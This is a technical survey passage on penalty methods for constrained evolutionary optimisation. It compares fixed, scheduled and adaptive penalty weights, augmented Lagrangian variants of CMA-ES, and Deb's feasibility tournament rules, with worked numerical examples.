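The heavy-penalty group tends to contain safe designs that weigh too much, while the mild-penalty group tends to contain light designs that fail. Using two penalty weights can also solve the gap example. Candidates chosen at R = 0.9 cross the gap and continue to 12, while the separate ranking at R = 1.1 keeps 10 in first place.

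The test problem was to design the laminated composite plate from the previous section with as few layers as possible. The penalty multiplies the number of layers N instead of adding to it. A design that can carry only a fraction λ of the required load scores N/λ^p, so the exponent p acts as the penalty weight. The researchers ran 3,000 searches per setting and counted how many structural analyses the algorithm needed for 80 per cent of them to find a practically optimal design.

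| Penalty exponent | Analyses needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 alone | not reached (15 per cent success after 6,000) |
| 0.5 alone | 1,380 |
| 5.0 alone | 3,980 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1,270 |
| 5.0 and 0.4 | 3,350 |
| 5.0 and 0.5 | 990 |

(The paper prints the last pair as 0.5 and 0.5, evidently a misprint, since it compares only pairs of different values.)

With the penalty set at 0.4, most searches got stuck at an infeasible design, even though the best feasible design had the best score. The feasible design had 48 layers and scored 47.9 (lower is better), including a small bonus for spare strength. The infeasible design had 44 layers and about 80 per cent of the required strength, and it scored roughly 48.1. The penalty was therefore just above the minimum, as the minimum penalty rule advises. At 0.5 the infeasible design scores about 49.2, and the problem largely goes away.

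Combining the two badly chosen exponents, 5.0 and 0.4, worked better than using either alone, but needed more than twice as many analyses as a single well-chosen one. The best pair included the best single exponent and needed 28 per cent fewer analyses than that exponent alone. Segregation seems to make a poor choice less harmful without removing the need to choose. Coello Coello makes a similar criticism, noting that even the algorithm's designers found it hard to suggest values for an unfamiliar problem.

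The feasible-infeasible two-population algorithm of Kimbrough and colleagues needs no penalty weight because feasible and infeasible candidates never compete with each other. It keeps them in separate populations, ranks the feasible ones by objective and the infeasible ones by violation alone, and moves any offspring that crosses the feasibility boundary to the other population. Kimbrough and colleagues tracked the average position of each population and found that the two averages approached each other and then stabilised. The best solution inherited some of its genetic material, and sometimes most of it, from the infeasible population.

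This algorithm is not guaranteed to cross every gap. In the whole-number example, 4 and 6 both have a violation of 1 and 5 has a violation of 2, so selection among infeasible candidates favors 4 and 6 over 5. A candidate at 5 has to survive long enough to produce one at 6.

### Evidence from reliability design

Reliability design means choosing components and spares to make a system as likely as possible to keep working, within limits on cost and weight. Extra spares usually improve reliability, so good designs tend to lie close to those limits. Coit and Smith (1996), in *Penalty guided genetic search for reliability design optimization*, searched both feasible and infeasible designs with a penalty that adapts during the run. On 33 test problems from the literature, they got better results than earlier methods. Coello Coello reports a comparison in which the adaptive penalty led to better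 final designs than the death penalty and converged better on the best one. Some of this advantage may come from the adaptation, however, because the winning algorithm both kept infeasible candidates and adjusted its penalty weight.

Infeasible candidates may also be useful in reliability methods that are not evolutionary. Agarwal and Gupta (2005) note that most heuristics for reliability problems stay within the feasible region. The one they consider perhaps the most efficient in solution quality enters a limited part of the infeasible region and returns, possibly with a better design.

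### What runtime theory adds

Yu and Zhou (2008), in *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, showed that using infeasible candidates can reduce the expected number of evaluations an evolutionary algorithm needs from exponential to polynomial in the size of the problem. They also derived one condition that is sufficient for infeasible candidates to help and another that is necessary.

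A rough calculation shows how much slower a search can be when it rejects infeasible candidates instead of penalizing them. Suppose a candidate is a string of 100 bits, each of which flips with probability 1/100 per attempt, and the search must change four particular bits to get from one feasible region to another. If every string in between is infeasible, rejection requires all four bits to flip at once while the others stay the same, which takes about 260 million attempts on average. If the penalty is mild enough that each single flip improves the score, and the flips must happen in a fixed order, the crossing takes about 1,100 attempts on average. The gap widens quickly as more bits have to change.

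Infeasible candidates can also do harm. In the whole-number example, a search that starts at 7 reaches 10 and stays there under rejection, but a penalty with R = 0.5 takes it on to 12. *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) re-examined an earlier argument, based on two simple test problems, that keeping infeasible candidates can help or hinder depending on how the scores are laid out. It concluded that the important effect was on the probability of finding the best solution at all, not on how the running time grows. The whole-number search with steps of 1 or 2 behaves this way, since it either skips over 3 early on or stays there however long it runs. The paper also found that treating constraints as separate objectives worked better than the earlier single-objective approaches.

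### When rejection is enough

Michalewicz and colleagues expect rejecting infeasible candidates to work reasonably well when the feasible region is convex and makes up a reasonable part of the search space. In a convex region, the straight line between any two feasible candidates is feasible, so there are no gaps to cross and averaging two feasible parents always gives a feasible child. A region that is connected but not convex can still trap the search. In a horseshoe-shaped region, a feasible path connects the two tips, but if the objective gets worse around the bend, a search at one tip will stay there if it never accepts worse moves.

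If the feasible region is small, a random first generation could easily miss it altogether, even if the region is convex. For example, a ball that just fits inside a cube fills 52 per cent of it in three dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten. A user who already has a feasible design can start the search from that instead of from a random generation.

Tauritz recommends rejection only if the search can reach the best solution from its starting population, and if generating and checking the discarded candidates takes less computation than using a penalty or producing only feasible candidates. The computation spent on discarded candidates is easy to estimate by counting rejections in a short trial run. It is much harder to establish whether the search can reach the best solution, because a search stuck at a worse solution gives no sign that a better one exists.

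## Does raising the penalty during the run help?

A dynamic penalty follows a schedule that the user sets in advance, normally one that raises the weight R from one generation to the next. Early in the run infeasible candidates cost little, so the population can move through them. By the end they cost so much that only feasible candidates survive. (Usage varies. Si, Shen and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Penalty Function for Constrained Optimization*, call a weight dynamic although it responds to the share of feasible candidates and not to the generation number.)

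In the whole-number example from the previous section, no fixed weight R lets the search both cross the gap and stop at 10, the best feasible candidate. Starting R at 0.5 and later raising it to 2 does both. The search first crosses the gap and continues to 12, then moves back to 10 once R reaches 2 and stays there.

Michalewicz and colleagues quote a 1989 claim by Siedlecki and Sklansky that a genetic algorithm with a variable penalty weight outperforms one with a fixed weight.

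### Tying the weight to the generation number

In 1994 Joines and Houck proposed what became the standard schedule. They drew on classical nonlinear programming and on simulated annealing, a search method that accepts worse moves freely at first and rarely later, by analogy with slowly cooling metal. A candidate's score in generation t is

F(x) = f(x) + (C t)^a v(x)

with C = 0.5 and a equal to 1 or 2. The exponent on the violations inside v was also 1 or 2.

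| Generation | Weight for a = 1 | Weight for a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250,000 |

How long the lenient phase lasts depends on the problem. In the (x − 2)² example, the weight of a linear penalty has to reach 2. With a = 2 it passes that level in generation 3, so there is hardly any lenient phase. A problem that needs a weight of 10,000 gets there in generation 200. With a = 1 the same problem would take 20,000 generations, and any shorter run would end with infeasible candidates still ranked ahead of feasible ones. The user still has to guess the critical weight, and now also when the run should reach it. Coello Coello reports that solution quality was very sensitive to both exponents and that there was no clear guidance on C.

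Joines and Houck also tried an exponential version, which adds e^((C t)^a v(x)), with C = 0.05 and a = 1. It had limited success, mainly because they had not normalised their constraints and the penalties overflowed, exceeding the largest number the computer could store (about e^709 in standard double precision). In generation 1,000 the exponent is 50v, so any violation above about 14 causes overflow. If a beam exceeded its stress limit by 2,000,000 pascals, the penalty would overflow in the first generation. After normalisation the same violation is 0.01, which adds only 1.65 in generation 1,000, compared with 1 for a feasible candidate.

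### The shape of the curve

Kazarlis and Petridis tied the penalty weight to the fraction of the run completed, so a longer run stretches the schedule without raising its final level. They multiplied the full penalty by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over G generations, and compared six shapes for the rise: linear, quadratic, cubic, quartic, exponential and a five-step staircase. The two test problems were cutting stock, which means cutting ordered pieces from standard material with little waste, and unit commitment, which means deciding which power stations to run each hour to meet demand cheaply.

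According to Coello Coello, scaling the penalty by (g/G)² performed best overall, where g is the current generation and G is the total number of generations. The penalty is then 1 per cent of its full size after a tenth of the run, 25 per cent at the halfway point and 81 per cent after nine tenths. At the halfway point, a linear curve would put it at 50 per cent and a quartic one at about 6 per cent.

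In an earlier paper, *A genetic algorithm solution to the unit commitment problem*, Kazarlis, Bakirtzis and Petridis reported that a simple genetic algorithm came close to the optimum but usually missed it. They got satisfactory solutions after using a varying penalty and adding operators designed for the problem, so it is hard to credit the penalty alone.

Crossley and Williams, however, got the best overall results on four engineering problems with a weight that grew linearly with the generation number. Quadratic growth did poorly. They concluded that the best choice depends on the problem. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a schedule's effect depends on its final level as well as its shape. Kazarlis and Petridis set the severity of the full penalty to 1,000, without explaining why. The Joines-Houck schedule with a = 2 has the same quadratic shape but reaches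 6.25 million after 5,000 generations.

### Raising the weight in stages

Michalewicz and Attia, in *Evolutionary Optimization of Constrained Problems*, hold the weight constant until the search has converged, and only then raise it. They call their control parameter the temperature, T, and add

(1/(2T)) × (the sum of squared violations)

to the objective. In the standard version T starts at 1 and falls tenfold at each stage until it reaches 0.000001, so the weight goes from 0.5 to 5, then 50, and finally 500,000. The penalty covers only nonlinear constraints, because special operators keep every candidate within the linear ones. Each stage begins with 70 identical copies of the best candidate from the stage before, and mutation has to restore the variety.

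The formula comes from a classical method that had fallen out of use. Classical programs minimised the penalised function with Newton's method, which uses second derivatives and became numerically unreliable as T shrank. A genetic algorithm doesn't use derivatives, so it avoids this difficulty.

One of their examples is to minimise x₁x₂² subject to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2. The search starts from a feasible point, (−0.99, −0.99), so the first stage has no penalty. That stage ends at (−1.5, −1.5), where the sum of squares exceeds the limit by 2.5. With T = 0.1, the next stage cuts the excess to about 0.083, and with T = 0.01 it falls to about 0.008. As usual with a squared penalty, the search approaches the optimum from the infeasible side, and here making the weight ten times larger cuts the violation to about a tenth.

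Michalewicz and Attia's five test problems needed between one and twelve stages, and the results depended on the rate of cooling. On a problem with two variables, the standard tenfold cuts did not give good results, but when they started at T = 5 and halved it each time, the search came very close to the optimum in three stages. By contrast, in Michalewicz's later comparison of six methods, cutting T a hundredfold at each stage significantly improved the results on the ten-variable problem. Annealing gave the best results of the six methods on three of the five problems in that comparison, but a user with a new problem can't tell in advance whether to cool faster or slower.

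Carlson Skalak and colleagues tried to fit the schedule to the problem by setting the starting temperature to the mean constraint violation. Coello Coello reports that this was useful on some engineering problems, but he still considers the choice of temperatures the most critical issue with the approach.

### When the lenient phase leads the wrong way

In the gap example, the early phase takes the search past the best feasible candidate, and the later phase brings it back. Whether the search returns like this depends on where the unconstrained optimum lies. Runarsson and Yao (2000) argue in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* that a rising penalty works well when the unconstrained optimum is close to the constrained one. If the two are far apart, the low early weight drives the population towards the unconstrained optimum and away from the constrained one.

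This happens in a slightly modified version of the example. The feasible numbers are now 0 to 3 and 11 to 14, and the objective is lowest at 8, rising by 1 per step to the left and 2 per step to the right. The best feasible candidate is 3.

| x | Objective | v | Score at R = 0.5 | Score at R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 11 |
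| 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 11 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A search that starts at 5 with a fixed weight of 3 goes straight to 3. If the weight starts at 0.5, the search goes to 8 instead. When the weight rises to 3, the search moves to 11, the nearest feasible number, and stops there. Keeping a record of the best feasible candidate doesn't help, because the search never visits 3. Using a population doesn't help much either, because at a weight of 0.5 the candidate at 8 beats all the others and its copies soon replace them.

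### When the weight rises too fast

A schedule can also end exploration too early. Michalewicz tested the Joines-Houck schedule over 5,000 generations and found that the weight often grew too fast to be useful. In most experiments the best candidate appeared in the early generations, and after that the search had little chance of escaping a local optimum. The heaviest weight in his test of a four-level static penalty was 1,000. With C = 0.5 and a = 2, the schedule passes that weight in generation 64, so almost 99 per cent of the run took place under a heavier penalty than the static method ever applied.

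The schedule still beat the static levels on almost all of the five problems. It did very well on the two with quadratic objectives, and Coello Coello thinks it does so only on objectives of that kind. On other objectives, he reports, it usually converged either to an infeasible solution or to a feasible one far from the optimum.

A run can end with an infeasible solution even when the penalty weight reaches the millions. On Michalewicz's eight-variable problem, the median run ended with an objective of about 4,213, when the best feasible value is about 7,049, and it broke three constraints by more than 0.1 each. Under the final weight, those violations added a penalty of at least 187,500, far more than the roughly 2,800 by which the objective was lower. But selection can only choose among candidates in the population, which had presumably converged around the infeasible solution by then.

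Mendivil and Shonkwiler, in *Annealing a Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, proved that as such a run continues indefinitely, the probability of an entirely feasible population tends to 1 under two conditions. An infeasible member must always have some minimum chance of being replaced by a feasible one, and the chance of gaining infeasible members must shrink to zero. These conditions do not guarantee an optimal population, and the paper gives a counterexample with eight candidates, the three-bit strings from 000 to 111.

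In this example, higher values are better. The string 000 is feasible and worth 2, and 111 is feasible and worth 3. The other six strings are infeasible and worth 1, and the penalty divides that value by the generation number t. A population of four evolves by proportional selection, crossover and at most one bit flip per generation. If 111 has not appeared by generation N, the probability that it appears later approaches zero as N grows.

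This is because a population of 000s needs three flips to produce 111, so selection has to pick an infeasible string at least twice along the way. In generation t, each pick has a probability of roughly 1/t, so both together have a probability of roughly 1/t². Summed over all generations after N, this is proportional to 1/N. Running the algorithm longer hardly helps, because the penalty grows too fast for the extra generations to make up for it.

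Mendivil and Shonkwiler describe two fixes that do guarantee the optimum in the limit. One redesigns the genetic operators, and the other adds a step that accepts or rejects each new population under a rule that slowly tightens. These guarantees assume unlimited running time, so they provide little assurance for a run of a few thousand generations.

### Two schedules against stochastic ranking

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that used different algorithms on different problems. Runarsson and Yao ran a more controlled test. They had obtained good results with stochastic ranking, which randomly chooses whether to compare infeasible candidates by objective or by violation. To check whether those results came from their evolution strategy rather than the ranking, they kept the strategy and replaced the ranking with the Joines-Houck penalty. The strategy bred 200 offspring per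 generation and kept the best 30, for 1,750 generations on all but one problem. They tested two penalty schedules, g/2 and (g/2)², on 13 benchmark problems with 30 runs on each. By generation 1,750, these schedules give weights of 875 and 765,625.

Against the schedule g/2, stochastic ranking was better on ten of the 13 problems by all four measures: the best, median, mean and worst result. The other three were mixed:

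- On g02 the schedule found the better best solution, but its median, mean and worst results were poorer.
- On g09 it was the other way round. Stochastic ranking found the optimum, while the schedule had the better median, mean and worst results.
- On g12 the two methods performed the same. The feasible region there consists of many separate spheres, but the unconstrained optimum happens to lie inside one of them, so a weak early penalty leads the population to the right place.

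With a penalty weight of g/2, none of the 30 runs found a feasible solution to g03, whereas stochastic ranking reached the optimum in every run. The problem is to maximise 100,000 times the product of ten variables between 0 and 1 whose squares must add up to 1. The best feasible value is 1. Setting all ten variables to 1 gives a value of 100,000, but the squares then add up to 10, a violation of 9. The penalty is the weight times the squared violation, so at the final weight of 875 it is 81 × 875 = 70,875, and this infeasible candidate still scores about 29,000 more than the feasible optimum. With a weight of (g/2)², it scores below the optimum after about 70 generations, and runs with that schedule did find feasible solutions.

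The steeper schedule improved the results on most problems. It was better than stochastic ranking only on g02, although stochastic ranking took slightly longer to find its best solutions.

The comparison somewhat favours stochastic ranking, because Runarsson and Yao ran it at many settings on these problems but tried only two penalty schedules. A schedule tuned to each problem might have come closer to its results. But the tuning would have to differ between problems, since the change that produced feasible solutions on g03 also removed the schedule's advantage on g09.

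## Can the algorithm set its own penalty weight?

An adaptive penalty changes the weight R in response to the state of the search. It raises R when the best candidates keep breaking constraints and lowers R when they are all feasible, so the user doesn't have to know the critical weight or guess when the run should reach it. The idea dates from the early days of penalties in genetic algorithms, when *Constrained Genetic Optimization via Dynamic Reward-penalty Balancing* (Siedlecki and Sklansky, 1989, reprinted 1993) applied it to pattern recognition. Later adaptive rules differ mainly in what they measure.

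### Following the best candidate

In the 1990s, Bean and Hadj-Alouane proposed a rule that depends only on the best candidate of each generation. Coello Coello gives it as follows:

- If the best candidate was feasible in all of the last k generations, divide R by β₁.
- If it was infeasible in all of them, multiply R by β₂.
- Otherwise, leave R alone.

Both factors are greater than 1, and β₁ is larger than β₂. With linear violation, beam A from the earlier sections scores better than its repaired version when R is below 100 and worse when R is above 100. Suppose both beams stay in the population, R starts at 40, k is 3, β₁ is 3 and β₂ is 2.

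| Generations | R | Best candidate | Next R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 40 | infeasible | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | infeasible | 160 |
| 5–7 | 160 | feasible | 53 |
| 8–10 | 53 | infeasible | 107 |
| 11–13 | 107 | feasible | 36 |

R never settles but keeps crossing the critical weight, so infeasible candidates rank first for a few generations, then feasible ones. If both factors were 2, R would alternate between 80 and 160 for the rest of the run, never getting closer to 100. Factors of 2 and 3 prevent this because no power of 2 equals a power of 3, so R never returns to the same value. Unequal factors can still make R cycle. With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 2, R would go from 40 to 80 to 160 and back to 40.

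The rule suits the integer problems that Hadj-Alouane and Bean studied better than it suits continuous ones. Their penalty squares the violation of each inequality, so the minimum of the penalized objective can stay slightly infeasible at every finite weight, as in the (x − 2)² example. A search that tracked such a minimum closely would have an infeasible best candidate in every generation. After the first k generations, R would then double every generation, growing by a factor of about a billion in thirty generations. In practice, a tolerance on the constraint or the limited precision of the stored variables would eventually stop the growth.

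Rasheed used slightly different conditions. R goes up when the best candidate is infeasible and comes down only when the entire population is feasible. If the best candidate is feasible and some others are not, R stays the same. The minimum penalty rule is meant to produce this situation, but Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule would lower R after k such generations. Rasheed applied the method to several engineering problems, including the design of a supersonic transport aircraft. The method needs a starting value for R, and Coello Coello points out that Rasheed's formula for this value assumes that the constraints and the objective have similar magnitudes.

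### A threshold for "nearly feasible"

Smith and Tate, and later Coit and Smith, derived the size of the penalty from the best objective values found so far. For one constraint, the score is

F(x) = f(x) + (B_feasible − B_all) × (v(x)/NFT)²

where B_feasible is the best objective among feasible candidates and B_all is the best among all candidates, ignoring penalties. NFT is the near-feasibility threshold, the violation up to which the user regards a candidate as reasonably close to feasible. The exponent can vary, but Coit and Smith suggested 2.

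Suppose the best feasible candidate has an objective of 100 and the best candidate overall has an objective of 80, a difference of 20. If the second candidate lies at the threshold, it scores 80 + 20 = 100 and ties with the best feasible one. At half the threshold it scores 80 + 5 = 85 and ranks ahead, and at twice the threshold it scores 80 + 80 = 160 and ranks behind. No candidate beyond the threshold can outrank the best feasible one, because its objective is at least B_all and its penalty is more than the difference. The difference is in units of the objective, so multiplying the objective by 1,000 also multiplies the penalty by 1,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas a fixed R would need to be reset.

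The threshold itself is in units of the constraint, and the user has to choose it. A constant threshold would also let slightly infeasible candidates win until the end of the run. Coit and Smith therefore proposed shrinking it according to

NFT = NFT₀ / (1 + ct)

where NFT₀ is the starting threshold, t is the generation number and c sets the speed. With NFT₀ = 0.2 and c = 0.04, an 80 candidate with a violation of 0.1 scores 85 at the start, 100 in generation 25 and 205 in generation 100, if the two best objectives do not change. This part of the method is a schedule, with the weakness of the schedules in the previous section: the threshold can approach zero too quickly or too slowly.

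*Adaptive Penalty Methods for Genetic Optimization of Constrained Combinatorial Problems*, by Coit, Smith and Tate (1996), reports tests on arranging departments of different sizes in a building and on allocating spare components in a reliability design. The results were robust to the parameter settings, the random seed, and the number and tightness of the constraints. This is better evidence than most adaptive methods have, although Coello Coello notes that the technique had apparently been used only on combinatorial problems. He also warns that the penalty disappears when B_feasible equals B_all.

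Gen and Cheng avoided choosing a threshold by dividing each violation by the largest violation of that constraint in the current population. They maximise the objective, and the penalty reduces it by a percentage. With one constraint and an exponent of 2, a violation of 0.1 reduces a candidate's value by 1 per cent when the worst violation in the population is 1, and by 25 per cent when the worst is 0.2. The penalty for a given violation therefore increases as the population approaches the feasible region, without any schedule. Gen and Cheng described the method as independent of the problem, but Coello Coello found that they had apparently applied it to only one problem.

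### Controlling the share of feasible candidates

An algorithm can use information from the whole population, as well as from the best candidate, to judge whether its penalty weight is right. Around 2000, Ben Hamida and Schoenauer took this approach in ASCHEA, the Adaptive Segregational Constraint Handling Evolutionary Algorithm. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization* (2025), ASCHEA compares the proportion of feasible candidates with a target in every generation and increases the penalty weights when the proportion is too low.

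When the optimum lies on the boundary, a mixed population is a sensible target because it keeps candidates on both sides of it. For other problems, the target may be impossible to reach. If the objective is best deep inside the feasible region, the whole population may become feasible whatever the weight, and lowering R does no harm. An equality constraint with a narrow tolerance causes more trouble, because almost every mutation of a feasible candidate falls outside the tolerance. The feasible share then stays low, and R keeps growing until the method is close to a death penalty.

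The measured share of feasible candidates is also noisy in a small population. If each new candidate has an even chance of being feasible, the measured share among 20 candidates will be 40 per cent or less in about a quarter of generations, just by chance. With 200 candidates, this happens in about 0.3 per cent of generations. A rule that reacts to every such dip would often raise R for no reason, and one that averages over many generations would be slow to respond to a real change.

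### One weight for each constraint

All of these rules can raise or lower the penalty as a whole, but one constraint may be much harder to satisfy than the rest. Eiben and colleagues dealt with this in graph colouring, where the task is to give each node of a network one of three colours so that no two connected nodes match. A candidate's score is the sum of the weights of the nodes it leaves uncoloured. During the run, the algorithm raises the weights of the nodes that prove hard to colour.

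For example, suppose one colouring leaves only node 7 uncoloured and another leaves only node 3. With equal weights they tie. If node 7 has repeatedly remained uncoloured and its weight has risen to 6 while node 3's is still 1, the second colouring scores better, and the search shifts towards colouring the difficult node first. Changing the weights can also free a search from a local optimum, because each change worsens the score of the colouring where it is stuck. Coello Coello reports that the method outperformed both DSatur, a powerful traditional colouring technique, and a genetic algorithm designed for grouping problems.

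But graph colouring of this kind has no objective beyond satisfying the constraints, so the weights only have to rank the constraints against each other. The beam problem also needs a rate for converting violation into kilograms, and that rate has proved the hardest part to set. The success in graph colouring is therefore little evidence that the same approach would find a good R for the beam.

### Evolving the weights

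Coello Coello's own proposal was to optimise the weights with a second evolutionary algorithm. Each member of the second population is a pair of weights, w₁ and w₂. In a candidate's score, w₁ multiplies the total violation and w₂ multiplies the number of violated constraints.

The method evaluates a pair of weights by using it to evolve the candidates for a set number of generations. A pair scores well if it produces many feasible candidates and their objective values are good on average. Infeasible candidates don't count, because otherwise pairs with weights near zero would score very well. After evaluating every pair, the method applies selection, crossover and mutation to the pairs and starts again.

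This requires one loop inside another. With 60 candidates, 25 generations per pair, 30 pairs and 20 rounds of evolving the pairs, the method uses 60 × 25 × 30 × 20 = 900,000 evaluations. One of Deb's runs on the welded beam used 40,080, so 900,000 would be enough for 22 such runs, each with a different fixed weight. The method also replaces two weights with four settings, namely the size and number of generations of each population. Coello Coello found that the results were more sensitive to the settings of the candidate population than to those of the weight population. He suggested running the evaluations in parallel, which would save time but not reduce the number of evaluations.

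### Learning the price of a constraint

The rules so far change R until the population behaves as desired. Augmented Lagrangian methods, which come from classical optimisation, estimate the Lagrange multiplier directly and need R only as a support. For one inequality constraint g(x) ≤ 0, the score is

F(x) = f(x) + λ g(x) + (R/2) g(x)²

as long as λ + R g(x) is at least zero. (Where the constraint has more slack than that, the score is f(x) − λ²/(2R), so further slack earns nothing.) Here λ is the current estimate of the multiplier. After finding the x with the best score, the method updates the estimate to

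λ + R g(x), or zero if that is negative.

A violated constraint therefore raises λ, and slack lowers it. In the (x − 2)² example, the true multiplier is 2 and the best feasible candidate is x = 1. Starting from λ = 0 and keeping R at 2 gives:

| Round | λ | Best-scoring x | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.0625 | 1.875 |

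Each round halves the violation, although R never changes, and the search reaches 1.008 in round 7. A plain squared penalty with the same R would stay at 1.5. Raising R to 18 makes the augmented method cut the violation tenfold per round but doesn't change the point it converges to.

R must still suit the scale of the constraint. If the user divides the constraint by 100, giving x/100 ≤ 0.01, the true multiplier becomes 200. With R = 2, each round then reduces the error by only 0.01 per cent, and halving it takes almost 7,000 rounds. Practical versions therefore need a second rule that adjusts R.

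Arnold and Porter brought the method to evolution strategies in 2015, using a strategy with one parent, one offspring and a single constraint. *Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling for CMA-ES* (Atamna, Auger and Hansen, 2016) extended it to the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). During the run, CMA-ES adapts how far it mutates in each direction, which helps when the objective is far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

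Their algorithm updates λ and R in every generation instead of waiting for each round to finish. It ranks the offspring by the current score, averages the best ones to get a new centre for the search, and updates λ from the constraint value at that centre. It raises R slightly if the constraint value is changing too slowly, or if the penalty affects the score too little compared with the movement of the search. Otherwise it lowers R. In ten dimensions an increase is 1.7 per cent and a decrease is 6.7 per cent, so R stays level when about four in five updates are increases.

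Atamna and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten-dimensional functions with one linear constraint, active at the optimum. They set the true multiplier to 1 and started λ at 5. The distance to the optimum and the error in λ shrank by a roughly constant factor per generation, and R settled at a steady value. On the simplest function, the algorithm needed up to 1.5 times as many evaluations as the earlier strategies with one parent. On a function a million times more sensitive in one direction than in another, it was about 167 times faster, because the earlier strategies could not adapt the shape of their mutations. But a single linear constraint is a very mild test, and the functions had no misleading local optima.

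Dufossé and Hansen (2021) moved on to problems with up to 28 constraints in *Augmented lagrangian, penalty techniques and surrogate modeling for constrained optimization with CMA-ES*. They proposed better default settings and found cases where the method failed. Some of these difficulties disappeared when the algorithm used surrogate models, which are simple approximations fitted to the constraint values it had already computed.

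*Classification-Based Linear Surrogate Modeling of Constraints for AL-CMA-ES* (Girardin, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses only the signs of the constraint values. A classifier learns to separate feasible from infeasible candidates, and the algorithm uses the linear boundary in place of the constraint. Rescaling a constraint no longer has any effect, because it doesn't change the sign, and the method works even when a simulator returns only "passed" or "failed". To the researchers' surprise, it solved classes of problems that the original method could not solve with the true values. The Python library for CMA-ES, pycma, includes an augmented Lagrangian that adapts its own coefficients.

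### How much the multiplier contributes

Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Hybrid Augmented Lagrangian Method for General Constrained Optimization via Evolutionary Algorithms*, ran an entire evolutionary search in each round of the classical augmented Lagrangian method. They tested four search algorithms on ten problems, with 100 runs on nine of them and 25 on the last. Particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move through the search space and are drawn towards the best positions found so far, performed best overall. With the augmented Lagrangian, it solved eight problems in every run. With an ordinary penalty that grew during the run, it solved only four in every run and never solved two of the others.

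They also kept the augmented method but switched off the updates of λ, which leaves a squared penalty with an adaptive R. This made no difference on the six problems whose true multipliers are zero, but every run failed on the other four. The failures probably exaggerate the value of the multiplier, because their rule lowers R whenever a constraint is satisfied to within a small tolerance. Lowering R is harmless when λ supplies the needed penalty, but without λ it weakens the squared penalty just as that penalty begins to work.

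An accurate multiplier wasn't always necessary to find the optimum. Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis suggest that good estimates go together with success, but on their second problem differential evolution found the optimum in all 100 runs with a typical error of about 2,300 in the multipliers, while another algorithm had an error of only 15 and succeeded in 53 runs.

Their version also beat the augmented Lagrangian in pycma, which they say needed considerable tuning. On one function with many local optima, CMA-ES found the best solution in 9 runs out of 100, while the particle swarm found it in all of them. But the swarm had 4,096 members, while CMA-ES started with six candidates, its default in two dimensions, and could double that number in up to three restarts. Much of the gap may come from this difference in population size rather than from constraint handling. On a much larger problem,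 with 5,000 variables, *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) reports that the pycma method improved the objective by 1.2 per cent in the first 5,000 or so evaluations and then stopped improving. That test used a simplified version of CMA-ES, which keeps the computation manageable but can't learn how the variables interact.

### Does the tuning disappear?

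Every method here still has parameters to set. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists the need to choose a window length and the extra parameters as the main criticisms of adaptive penalties. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello record the usual defence that these parameters are easier to set than the weight itself.

The defence is stronger for some settings than for others. A window of five generations, a factor of 2 and a target share of one half have no units, so values that worked on one problem have a fair chance of working on the next. The near-feasibility threshold has to change with the scale of the constraint, and Rasheed's starting weight, like R itself, depends on the scales of both the objective and the constraints. By this standard, the augmented Lagrangian leaves settings that are easier to tune than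 those of most alternatives, since λ and R both adapt and a poor starting value mainly slows the search. Printzios and Chatzilygeroudis could use the same update settings for all ten of their problems.

Settings without units can still matter a lot. Dufossé and Hansen changed the defaults when they moved to more constraints, and Dufossé and Atamna (2022), in *Benchmarking several strategies to update the penalty parameters in AL-CMA-ES*, compared several update rules on standard test problems. *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme case from optimisation with gradients. One version raised the penalty weight by 50 per cent at every update, and another did so only when the violation had not fallen enough. On one test problem, the first ended with a weight of about 4 × 10²¹ and failed, while the second succeeded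 with a weight of 128. The paper lists this problem among those where the first version failed, so the typical difference is presumably smaller.

Adapting the weight can also work worse than keeping it fixed. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compares a fixed multiplier with one that rises when few candidates in the current batch are feasible and falls otherwise. The fixed multiplier did as well or better on both test problems, one with 200 variables and one with 60, and its final result on the 60-variable problem was notably better. The paper attributes this to unreliable estimates of the feasible share in the early rounds. The test used only four random seeds, and the method isn't evolutionary, but the feedback is the same as in ASCHEA. On a new problem, however, the user would need trial runs to find a fixed multiplier that good.

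## Can candidates be compared without a penalty weight?

A penalty weight converts violation into units of the objective so that the algorithm can add the two. Deb removed the need for a weight by never adding them. Three rules decide each tournament between two candidates:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

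No comparison uses both the objective and the violation, so no weight is needed to convert one into the other. The algorithm doesn't have to compute the objective of an infeasible candidate. Deb likens this to design practice, where an engineer who finds that a beam fails doesn't work out its cost. He published the rules in 2000, citing a personal communication from Goldberg in 1992.

The same ordering can be written as a fitness formula:

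F(x) = f(x) if x is feasible
F(x) = f_max + v(x) if x is infeasible

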